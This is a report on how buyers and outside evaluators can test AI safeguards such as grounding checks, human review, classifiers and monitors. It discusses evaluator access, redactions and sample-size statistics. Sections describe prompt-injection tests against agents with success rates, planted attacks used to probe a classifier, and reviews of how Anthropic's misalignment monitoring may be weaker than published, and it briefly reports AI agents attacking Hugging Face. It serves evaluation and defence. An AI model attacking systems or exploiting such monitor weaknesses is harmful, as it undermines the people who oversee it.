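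Two experiments with real reviewers had different results. In one, a fact-checker built by Jain and colleagues was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. When people judged the 280 sentences on which it was least confident, accuracy rose to 89.3%, or 91.3% if they also saw its evidence. But these gains relied on the majority verdict of several people per sentence, and the researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on. A bank with one clerk reviewing each draft would probably see a smaller improvement.

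*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of tasks, including hard science questions and detecting deception. Combining people with an AI model raised accuracy from 68.9% for the model alone to 69.3%, but the study was too small to distinguish that from no improvement. The model was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of the items, so even sending people exactly those items would have raised accuracy to only 77.8%. On the deception tasks, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. None of the participants were recruited as experts, who might have corrected more of the model's mistakes.

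### Testing the whole system

A trial can compare outcomes with and without the whole arrangement, which avoids having to estimate each of these effects. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial with about 106,000 women in Sweden. For half the women, two radiologists read each set of breast X-rays without AI, which is standard practice in Europe. For the other half, AI software sorted the X-rays by risk. One radiologist read the low-risk ones and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious areas marked by the software. The counts below come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

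| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists with AI therefore found a larger share of cancers without raising more false alarms. An interim analysis had also found that they had 44% less reading to do.

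Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers showed, as they had set out to, that AI support was at most 20% worse on this measure. ecancer's report attributes the 12% reduction to AI without mentioning that it could be due to chance.

The increase from 73.8% to 80.5% may also overstate the benefit. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterward. Some of the other 65 may have been slow-growing cancers that would have caused symptoms much later or never. Finding them raises the share of cancers found at screening even if it doesn't help the patient.

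The trial's results reflect both the cancers that the AI and radiologists tend to miss together and how radiologists react to the software's marks, unlike tests of either alone. The radiologists were also doing their normal work, in which fewer than 1% of women have cancer. These conditions matter because a high detection rate doesn't guarantee that software will help radiologists. An earlier product that Alberdi and colleagues studied had marked about 90% of cancers in a previous evaluation. But a 2015 study of this type of software, with 271 radiologists and more than 300,000 patients, found that it didn't improve the radiologists' performance, according to *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence*.

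The Swedish trial tested sorting and marking the X-rays together, so it can't separate their effects. Another study, ScreenTrustCAD, used the AI as an independent third reader and hid its results from the radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this also outperformed conventional screening, so an AI system can help whether or not radiologists see its results.

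Such trials are slow and expensive. Enrollment in Sweden began in April 2021, and the full results appeared in January 2026, by which time a hospital might be buying different software. Even 106,000 women were too few to settle whether AI reduces cancers between screenings. For two groups of equal size, the number of such cancers needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true ratio *r* between the groups is roughly

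*D* = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln *r*)²

For a 12% reduction, *r* is 0.88 and *D* is about 1,900. In the trial, *D* was 175, so a conclusive trial would need about 1.2 million women.

A bank could run a trial much more cheaply, because its errors are more common and it doesn't have to wait years for them to appear. It could randomly assign customers' questions to the check alone or to the check plus a clerk, then have specialists compare the answers sent with the bank's records. It would need about 3,900 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 1.2% to 0.6%. Auditing both groups would take about 650 hours at five minutes per answer, and the bank would have to repeat the audit after any major change to the assistant, the check or the clerks' workload.

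## What access and independence does an outside tester need?

A bank can run such a trial because it has the drafts, the check's verdicts and the clerks' decisions. An outside tester sees only what the bank or its software vendor chooses to share, which limits what the tester can conclude. The tester also needs enough independence to choose difficult cases and publish bad results, but companies that grant deep access usually want some control over publication in return.

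### Five levels of access

| What the tester gets | What it can show about a grounding check | What it can show about human review |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary account | How often delivered answers are ungrounded, but not how many errors the check stopped | Almost nothing |
| A configurable test copy | Catch rate and false alarm rate on the tester's own documents | How well people hired for a study do with the same screen |
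| Raw scores and thresholds | The trade-off between misses and false alarms at every threshold | Which drafts would reach a reviewer |
| Production logs and review records | Base rate and precision in real traffic | Errors that reviewers approved, if the tester rereads a sample |
| Staff and internal documents | Settings and known failures that the company hasn't published | Whether reviewers have enough time, information and authority |

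A tester can learn more from an ordinary account when the vendor sells the grounding check as a separate service. The tester can then send known errors to Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's check and count how many it flags. If the check is part of a finished product, such as a legal research assistant, the tester sees only the answers that passed it.

An outside tester can estimate how many errors a grounding check catches by using a test copy of the system in which the check can be switched on and off. Suppose a tester asks a bank's assistant 1,000 questions with the check off and gets 50 ungrounded answers, then asks the same questions with the check on and gets 10. If the assistant wrote the same drafts both times, the check caught 80% of the errors. But a language model can write a different draft each time, and chance alone could easily change the 50 to 40 or 60. It is better if the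 tester can save the drafts from one run and put them through the check, because the drafts are then the same with and without it.

An outside tester can learn more from a check that returns scores than from one that returns only yes or no. Microsoft's check returns only yes or no in its faster mode, so a test gives one catch rate and one false alarm rate. Amazon's and Google's checks return scores, so a tester can calculate both rates at any threshold from a single run. A buyer can then choose a threshold based on how much missed errors and false alarms matter to it, instead of accepting the vendor's.

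The tester still lacks the base rate, which is how often questions from the bank's customers lead to ungrounded drafts. Only the bank can estimate this, using a few hundred of its own drafts, and it can then combine the estimate with the catch rate and false alarm rate that the tester measured. An outsider can therefore do most of the testing of a grounding check without the vendor's help.

### Why human review needs the operator's cooperation

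A tester who poses as a customer and gets 100 right answers from the bank can't tell whether the assistant got them right on its own or whether the check or a clerk caught its mistakes. The tester can't even tell whether a clerk opened the drafts.

A tester with a copy of the clerks' screen could hire people and plant errors in their work, much as the research firm did in Anthropic's experiment. This would show whether the screen makes errors easy to spot, but not how well the bank's own clerks do at four o'clock with 150 drafts still to read.

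An outside tester can use review records to run a blind second review if the bank hands over each approved draft with the sources the clerk saw. Planting errors takes more cooperation, because someone at the bank has to put them in the queue and take them out again. The tester should choose the errors and the dates, and as few people at the bank as possible should know them, to avoid leaks like those that officials suspected at American airports.

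Some failures don't appear in any record. If a supervisor releases flagged drafts every Friday to clear the queue, the log may show only that someone with the right password approved them, but the clerks would know about the practice. METR says that when it reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic, it used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. The internal documents are useful because nobody wrote them for the evaluator.

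Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same argument about AI developers. Many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model. Testing a finished model doesn't show whether the company's monitors cover every use or how its staff respond to a warning. Apollo, a British company that tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, benefits from this argument because it hopes to be an embedded evaluator itself. But the argument clearly applies to human review, which is a procedure.

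### What "third-party assessment" can mean

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the Forum's members, companies that build advanced AI, use outside testers. It lists three purposes, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own tests, and an assessor can do it in several ways. In a replication, the assessor reruns a test, often one whose result was surprising or close to a threshold, to see whether they can reproduce the result. They need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. In a methodology review, the assessor checks whether a test measures what the developer says it measures, but can't find mistakes made while running it. In a holistic review, the assessor examines the argument from the test results to the conclusion that the system is safe enough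 to use.

In a robustness assessment, outside testers use their own methods, which may include trying to bypass the safeguards. In supplementation, they provide skills or staff that the developer lacks, and may not evaluate the developer's claims.

A vendor could describe a replication, a robustness assessment or help with labeling data as third-party testing, though they support very different conclusions about a grounding check. Outsiders who replicated Blue Guardrails' test might get the same 94.4% and still learn nothing about how the check performs on documents the company had never handled. They could learn that from a robustness assessment that used a hospital's own documents. If they had only helped the vendor label its data, a buyer would learn nothing about whether the check works. The Frontier Model Forum leaves the timing and depth of assessments to developers, which benefits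 its members.

### Assurance levels

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion with very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. They designed the levels for companies that build the most capable AI. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for these companies' systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

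| Level | What the auditor can do | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Draw conclusions mainly about one system, relying heavily on information from the company | Yes, as the best existing practice |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole | Yes, as a near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | Take still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet |
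| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet |

The same distinctions apply to a bank audit. An auditor who receives 500 approved drafts and accepts the bank's word that they are a random sample is at something like AAL-1. An auditor who draws the sample directly from the bank's system and interviews clerks is closer to AAL-2. To rule out deception, the auditor would have to establish that the bank hadn't deleted records or moved its best clerks onto the queue that week. Most buyers don't need that much certainty about a fee schedule, but they should know which assumptions the auditor made.

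An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding holds, and the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change. For example, a finding about the Standard version of Amazon's check would lapse if the bank's settings reverted to Classic.

### Licences, legal risk and vendors who opt out

Some software licences contain a DeWitt clause, which forbids customers to publish benchmark results. The name comes from David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose published database tests displeased Oracle in the 1980s. A customer bound by such a clause can test a grounding check but can't share the results, so every other buyer has to pay to repeat the test.

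Testing a safeguard can also look like abuse. A tester may submit hundreds of false statements or repeatedly try to get a forbidden output, and the vendor may close the account or threaten to sue. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbors, which are promises or laws that protect people who do safety research and audits in good faith. The protection would cover only testers who follow established good practice, and it should not create a liability gap. Presumably, a tester whose carelessness exposed customers' records would still be liable. A safe harbor would protect testers who already have access, but it wouldn't require a vendor to share its logs.

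A vendor can also decline to take part. When the testing company Vals AI compared legal research tools in October 2025, neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters participated, so the results couldn't help the many law firms that use their products. A vendor may have good reasons to decline, such as a test that omits the workflow features its product depends on.

Voluntary participation can make a market look better than it is. Suppose ten vendors' tools have accuracies of 50%, 55% and so on up to 95%, and only those at 75% or above enter a benchmark. The published average is 85%, while the true average is 72.5%. The benchmark's organizers can reduce this bias by naming the vendors that refused and not letting vendors withdraw after seeing the scores. Publicity may help too, since Thomson Reuters gave the Stanford researchers access to its Westlaw tool only after they had published results for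 a different product.

### Who pays, and who knows whom

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Brundage and colleagues would also require evaluators to disclose financial ties, standardize contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and impose a waiting period on people who move between the industry and auditing. They recommend urgently exploring payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

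One solution is for the evaluator to refuse payment, as METR does. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. That is about half a year of one person's work, which someone else had to fund. Donors may fund a few such projects at the largest AI companies, but they are unlikely to fund one for every bank with a chatbot.

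An outside tester that refuses payment can still have personal ties to the companies it tests. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, arguing that the standards for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that its staff is too small, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time.

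The last objection is the hardest to answer. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but unlike a bank, Anthropic can send its examiners away. The objection about social ties is harder to judge. Few organizations have the skills for this work, and many of the people with those skills have worked together. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic on important points, so the ties don't prevent criticism, but readers can't tell whether they soften it.

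### Who chooses the cases

Anthropic used outside testers in two ways before it made its classifier the default in Claude Code. Both times, the testers withheld some cases from the company, and Anthropic published the results in the post that promoted the change.

In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that the classifier had missed, and Anthropic improved the classifier. Apollo then tested the new version on other attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

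Anthropic also reported that the miss rate on all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Those included the attacks Anthropic had used to improve the classifier, so the unseen set is the fairer test. If the old version had also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the new one would have missed nearly 8% of them (half of 12%, plus 2% of 88%). The published results don't include how many harmless actions the new version blocked, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught every attack.

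Anthropic commissioned the other test from Trajectory Labs. The firm wrote 72 scenarios in which an agent reads material containing hidden malicious instructions, and ran each one ten times against several AI models, with and without the products' safeguards.

| | Attacks that succeeded without the safeguard | Attacks that succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's latest models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
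| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% (137 of 720) | 5.83% (42 of 720) |

This result mainly reflects Anthropic's models rather than its safeguard. If the 0.09% covers the same three models as the 0%, about two of 2,160 attacks succeeded without the safeguard, so the safeguard had almost nothing to stop. The test is more informative about OpenAI's safeguard, which prevented about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI released a new version shortly before Anthropic published, so that figure may be out of date.

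The 0% is also less precise than it seems. If all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would support a true rate below about 0.4%, by the rule of three. But ten runs of the same scenario are likely to turn out alike. If they always did, there would be only 72 independent attempts, which would support a true rate below about 4%.

Withholding the scenarios from Anthropic made the test much more credible, because the company couldn't train its safeguard on them. But Anthropic commissioned the test, which it calls independent, and announced the results, including those for its competitor OpenAI. A test isn't independent if a seller or its competitor can decide whether the results are made public.

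### Who decides what the public reads

In June 2026, OpenAI could still block an outside tester's report entirely. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it the model's unedited reasoning and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual restrictions. In return, METR (2026) signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post.

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators more access, similar to an employee's. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had begun working there, and in November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations.

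| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in preset categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information; special rules cover what employees say |
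| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected internal tests and past transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information; no results about models used only inside OpenAI |

According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), the preset categories at Anthropic include customer data, privileged communications with lawyers and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the contents.

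OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit research lab Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. But Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation will receive the findings without redactions.

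Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), would matter most in a test of human review. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. If the bank had the same rule and a clerk told the tester that everyone approves drafts unread after lunch, the tester could publish this only if the bank confirmed it or the tester could prove it another way.

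Critics complain mainly about limited contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Von Arx values interviews because employees point out what an evaluator has missed. OpenAI's own *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as a reason for outside testing.

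OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists rules on resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and waiting periods. Mowshowitz welcomes the program because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it falls short of the September promise.

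The four assessors don't all do the same job. METR will set its own priorities in examining OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers to help them make improvements. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work resembles contract work. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, it is closer to supplementation, and a buyer shouldn't count it as a check on OpenAI's claims.

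### How withheld evidence changed a verdict

Anthropic publishes a report on the risks from its models and keeps a fuller version for internal use. The public version of the *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an appendix on how the company monitors its models' activity. This safeguard is meant to detect harmful actions by a model in time to limit the damage.

METR read the internal version of the section it assessed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and it gave less credit to the safeguards. Examples left out of the public version made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

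The reviewers had less access than METR's resident staff later received. They worked from a single document, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, though it did neither. Even so, reading the omitted examples changed their view of the safeguard, though not their overall conclusion. Someone with only the public report could have agreed that the risk was low but relied on the monitoring for the wrong reason.

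Anthropic may have left out the examples for security reasons rather than to look better. A description of how a monitor failed is usually more useful to an attacker than a description of how it succeeded. Redacting for security therefore tends to remove more of the evidence against a safeguard than of the evidence for it, so the full version of any redacted report on a safeguard is probably somewhat less flattering.

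The same August report gives another example, about the pace of research. The public version said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Both versions were consistent with the data, but a reader of the public one would probably have imagined a number well below 1.97.

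METR used the private report and other internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't fully check this judgment because, Bot Mutiny reports, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its accompanying study of the speed-up.

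### The reasons for secrecy

Companies give several reasons for limiting access and publication. Anthropic argues that some information about its safety work would help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The Frontier Model Forum adds that outsiders sometimes can't repeat a test without seeing trade secrets or using systems that a company can't share securely. A bank also has reason to limit access because its logs contain customers' questions and account details.

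Brundage and colleagues accept that much of this information should stay confidential, but think auditors should still have access to it. A company can show the most sensitive material to a few auditors on its own premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or have AI software summarize it. The auditors then publish their conclusions. An evaluator can also review a company's redactions. When Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the full text and judged whether the redactions were reasonable in scope and justification.

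Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, not just their conclusions. Outside scientists could then judge the evaluators as well as the companies, and a company would gain less by hiring a lenient evaluator. Rival companies could also copy safety methods that work. Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack for METR, concedes that this has limits. METR's report on the attack described its methods but didn't include its prompts or code.

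Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A resident evaluator's findings are hard to repeat because nobody else has the same access.

Testers and vendors both have reason to keep tests secret. Once a test is public, developers can train on it, which makes later scores less meaningful. The usual remedy is to hold back some cases, as the Stanford researchers did.

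Most of these reasons apply only weakly to a grounding check. A tester can write documents about an imaginary bank, with no customer data in them, and publish the errors the check missed. A catch rate reveals little about how the vendor built the product. Attackers might use the missed errors to get false statements past the check, but most of a bank's wrong answers are accidents.

For human review, privacy is a good reason to keep drafts and clerks' individual scores confidential, but not to withhold the totals. A bank can report, without identifying any customer or employee, that its clerks caught 60 of the 100 errors an outside tester planted.

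## How can a buyer compare two safeguards?

A buyer can test both safeguards on its own documents and questions, which no vendor's benchmark contains. For example, if the bank is choosing between two grounding checks for its assistant, it needs little from the vendors beyond trial accounts and permission to test.

### A procedure for the bank

The bank starts by writing down the harm it wants to prevent, for example that a customer acts on a charge that isn't in the fee schedule. This settles what counts as an error, which here includes a wrong charge but not a clumsy sentence. The bank should also set a price for a missed error and for a false alarm before it sees any results. Otherwise it could be tempted to choose prices that favor the cheaper or more familiar product.

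Next, the bank draws a random sample of real customer questions, along with the passages the assistant retrieved and the drafts it wrote, to estimate the base rate of errors. If errors are rare, the bank can add unanswerable questions, its longest contracts and drafts it knows to be wrong, but it must count these separately because they would inflate the base rate. It saves each draft once and sends the same drafts to both checks.

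Two people who know the fee schedule then independently label every draft before either check runs, and a third person settles any disagreements. Wrong labels limit how well any check can score, so the bank should record how often the two labelers disagreed.

Using a language model to label the drafts would save most of this work, but Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against running statistical tests directly on a model's scores. In Arawjo's simulations, this produced too many false findings. For many measures of agreement, the risk was highest when the model agreed almost perfectly with people. A small but consistent bias, such as a preference for longer answers, can look like a real difference between two products. Arawjo recommends having people label some of the cases, estimating the model's bias from those labels and correcting the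 results for it. The paper's software requires at least 15 human labels to do this.

The bank now divides the cases at random into two parts. It uses one part to set the thresholds for both checks, then runs the checks on the other part with those thresholds unchanged. It should record the version and settings of each product, since either can change the scores. It should also count time-outs and error messages separately from blocked answers, because a check that crashes on a wrong draft hasn't detected anything.

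The bank repeats the test after any update to a check or to the assistant. It can test a new check on its old cases if the vendors have never seen them. A new assistant makes different mistakes, so the bank will also need new drafts when the assistant changes.

### Comparing costs instead of catch rates

Suppose check A catches 80% of ungrounded answers and wrongly flags 10% of good ones, while check B catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. A missed error costs the bank $200 on average, and a false alarm costs $5 in staff time. The costs for 1,000 answers are as follows.

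| | Check A | Check B | No check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost if 5% of answers are ungrounded | 10 × $200 + 95 × $5 = $2,475 | 5 × $200 + 285 × $5 = $2,425 | 50 × $200 = $10,000 |
| Cost if 1% of answers are ungrounded | 2 × $200 + 99 × $5 = $895 | 1 × $200 + 297 × $5 = $1,685 | 10 × $200 = $2,000 |

B is slightly cheaper at a base rate of 5%, but costs nearly twice as much as A at 1%. With few errors to catch, B's higher catch rate saves little, while its false alarms cost about as much as before. In general, for a base rate *π*,

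expected cost per answer = *π* × (1 − catch rate) × cost of a miss + (1 − *π*) × false alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

The two checks cost the same when the base rate is 1 ÷ 21, or about 4.8%. B is cheaper above that rate and A is cheaper below it. If the bank chooses B and later switches to an assistant that makes fewer errors, A may become the cheaper check, even though neither check has changed.

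B's $50 advantage at a 5% base rate is also too small to rely on. Each additional percentage point of catch rate saves $100 per 1,000 answers, so A would be cheaper if its true catch rate were 81%.

The same thing happens with real products. Hu applied a similar formula to models that moderate content. OLMo was the best choice when no more than 5% of items were harmful and both kinds of mistake counted equally, because it raised few false alarms, even though it missed many harmful items. When a miss counted ten times as much as a false alarm, models that missed less did better. In the bank's example a miss costs 40 times as much as a false alarm, so a check like OLMo would be a poor choice.

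The comparison so far has used a fixed threshold for each product, but B may catch more errors only because it flags more answers. To find out which product better separates good answers from bad ones, the bank can adjust the thresholds so that both have the same false alarm rate, then compare their catch rates.

Under the simple bell-curve model from signal detection theory, A's *d′* is 2.12 and B's is 1.81. If the bank loosened A's settings until A also flagged 30% of good answers, A would catch about 94.5% of errors, compared with B's 90%. At a 5% base rate, A would then cost about $1,975, or $450 less than B. Comparing the products at their original thresholds would have led the bank to buy B, the weaker product.

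Real scores may not follow bell curves, so for each product the bank should try a range of thresholds on the cases it set aside for this purpose and use the cheapest one. If one product returns only yes or no, the bank would have to set the other product's threshold to match the yes-or-no product's false alarm rate.

### Could the difference be luck?

McNemar's test is the usual way to compare two checks that judge the same cases. It uses only the cases on which the checks disagree. Suppose the bank's test includes 100 ungrounded answers.

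| | B catches it | B misses it |
|---|---|---|
| A catches it | 74 | 6 |
| A misses it | 16 | 4 |

A catches 80 and B catches 90. The 74 answers that both caught and the 4 that both missed can't show which check is better. That leaves 22 answers, of which B alone caught 16 and A alone caught 6. If the checks were equally good, each of the 22 would be like a coin toss, and the test asks how often 22 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 16 to 6. With *b* and *c* for the two counts, the standard formula is

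(*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) = (16 − 6)² ÷ 22 ≈ 4.5

A result above 3.84 would occur less than about 5% of the time by luck alone, so by the usual standard B catches more errors. The result is close to the limit, though. An exact calculation of the coin tosses gives a probability of 5.2%, just above 5%, while a variant called mid-*p* gives 3.5%. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the exact version needs considerably more cases to detect a real difference, and recommends the standard formula or mid-*p* instead. The bank should choose a version before it sees the data.

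The buyer should also run the test separately on the good answers, to compare false alarms. A single test on all answers would give misses and false alarms equal weight.

#### How many cases the test needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the bank needs roughly

*n* = 7.85 × (share of cases on which the checks disagree) ÷ (difference in catch rate)²

If the checks disagree on 22% of ungrounded answers and their catch rates differ by 10 percentage points, *n* is about 173. All 173 answers have to be ungrounded, so at a base rate of 5% the bank would have to label about 3,500 randomly chosen drafts to find them. Adding known errors to the sample reduces the number of drafts the bank has to label.

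Halving the difference would quadruple the number if the checks still disagreed as often. The protocol for a medical study, *Diagnostic and therapeutic yield of a patient-controlled portable EEG device*, gives a similar example with two ways of diagnosing the same patients. If one method alone leads to a referral or treatment for 10% of patients and the other alone for 5%, the study needs 468 patients.

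The number of cases needed to compare two products depends on how often they disagree, which a buyer seldom knows in advance. *Sample size re-estimation in paired comparative diagnostic accuracy studies* (McCray, Titman and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem in a trial of two procedures for detecting pancreatic cancer. Detecting an increase in the catch rate from 81% to 90%, in a group where 47% of patients had cancer, would take between 186 and 598 patients, depending on how often the procedures disagreed. If 5% of patients had cancer, the same formula would give between about 1,750 and 5,600.

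McCray and colleagues recommend starting the study and then using the first results to estimate how many more cases it needs. After 187 patients, the two procedures had agreed so often that a simple recalculation lowered the estimate from 598 to 242. The researchers consider that calculation too crude because it ignores the uncertainty in the early results, and they offer a more careful one. The bank could likewise label a first batch, count the disagreements without judging which safeguard is better, and then decide how many more drafts to label.

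AI benchmarks often have too few questions to distinguish between the products they rank. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard, checking whether each test had enough questions for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the size reported. Eleven did not, including all seven in which the models differed by two percentage points or less. Every test had enough questions when the difference was more than five points.

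Similar questions add less information than the same number of varied ones. In one comparison that Kotawala examined, 432 questions seemed to be enough, but the difference between the models came mainly from particular subjects. Accounting for this raised the number required to 13,621. If half of the bank's test questions concern the same page of the fee schedule, its test is effectively smaller than the question count.

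### What a small buyer can learn from 100 to 200 cases

A credit union or small law firm might be able to label 200 drafts. If two experts each spend five minutes on every draft, they would need about 33 hours in total, plus some time for the tie-breaker. How much the buyer learns depends on how it chooses the drafts.

If 5% of drafts are ungrounded, a random sample of 200 will contain about 190 good drafts and 10 ungrounded ones. If a check flags 19 of the good drafts, the 95% confidence interval for its false alarm rate is about 6.5% to 15%, which is precise enough to plan staffing. But if it catches 8 of the 10 ungrounded drafts, the interval for its catch rate is much wider, from 49% to 94%.

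Those intervals come from a method designed for small samples. The margin-of-error formula from the section on planted errors would give an interval of 55% to 105%, but a catch rate can't exceed 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against that formula for small AI tests and recommends alternatives that take only a few lines of code.

A random sample of 200 drafts is also too small to settle the choice between A and B. If 10 of the 200 are ungrounded, the true base rate is probably between about 2.7% and 9%. B is cheaper above 4.8% and A is cheaper below it, so the bank wouldn't know which safeguard would cost less.

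A small buyer can learn more about the catch rate by testing 100 good drafts and 100 with a known error, and taking the base rate from a separate random sample. A catch rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 8 points. If the two checks disagreed on 22 of the 100 errors, the test could reliably detect a difference of about 13 points or more. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From* (2026), a study of AI systems that answer questions about videos, reports a similar limit. Two of its methods disagreed on 35 of 200 questions, so the comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least 8.3 points.

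According to *Qistas* (2026), which presents a method for testing whether language models are fair, a test with about 30 disagreements can reliably detect a preference of three to one, but not a milder one. The method's software reports any group of fewer than 25 pairs as an insufficient sample.

A test with 200 cases is still useful for rejecting a bad product. If a vendor advertises a catch rate of 90% and the check catches 40 of 100 real errors, luck can't explain the difference. The test may also show that a check can't accept the buyer's longest documents. The buyer can read every missed error too, which is rarely practical with a large benchmark. If most of the missed errors are omitted conditions, the buyer knows what its reviewers should look for.

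But the buyer can't conclude that a check with a lead of three or four points is better, or that severe errors are rare. By the rule of three, 200 answers without a severe error only support a rate below about 1.5%. A small buyer with too few cases to set some aside for choosing thresholds can use the vendors' defaults and compare the products by expected cost.

### What to ask about human review

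Suppliers of human review may quote the number of reviewers or their qualifications, but a buyer should ask for the results of planted-error tests instead. The buyer should also ask whether the supplier followed the usual precautions, such as keeping the planted items secret and planting errors at close to the real rate. A supplier that claims its reviewers catch 95% of errors may mean that they caught 19 out of 20 spelling mistakes in a training exercise. The buyer needs to know how many errors the test included, what kind they were, who chose them and how many good items the reviewers rejected.

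The buyer should also ask how many items each reviewer handles per hour at the busiest time, because a monthly average can hide short periods when reviewers are rushed. The supplier should be able to say whether the planted errors arrived during those busy hours.

The buyer then needs to ask who decides what happens to rejected items, how often that person releases them anyway, and whether a rejection creates extra work for the reviewer. A supplier that can't answer from its records doesn't know whether its reviewers' decisions have any effect. An internal team should answer the same questions, since a manager's own staff can be as overloaded as a contractor's.

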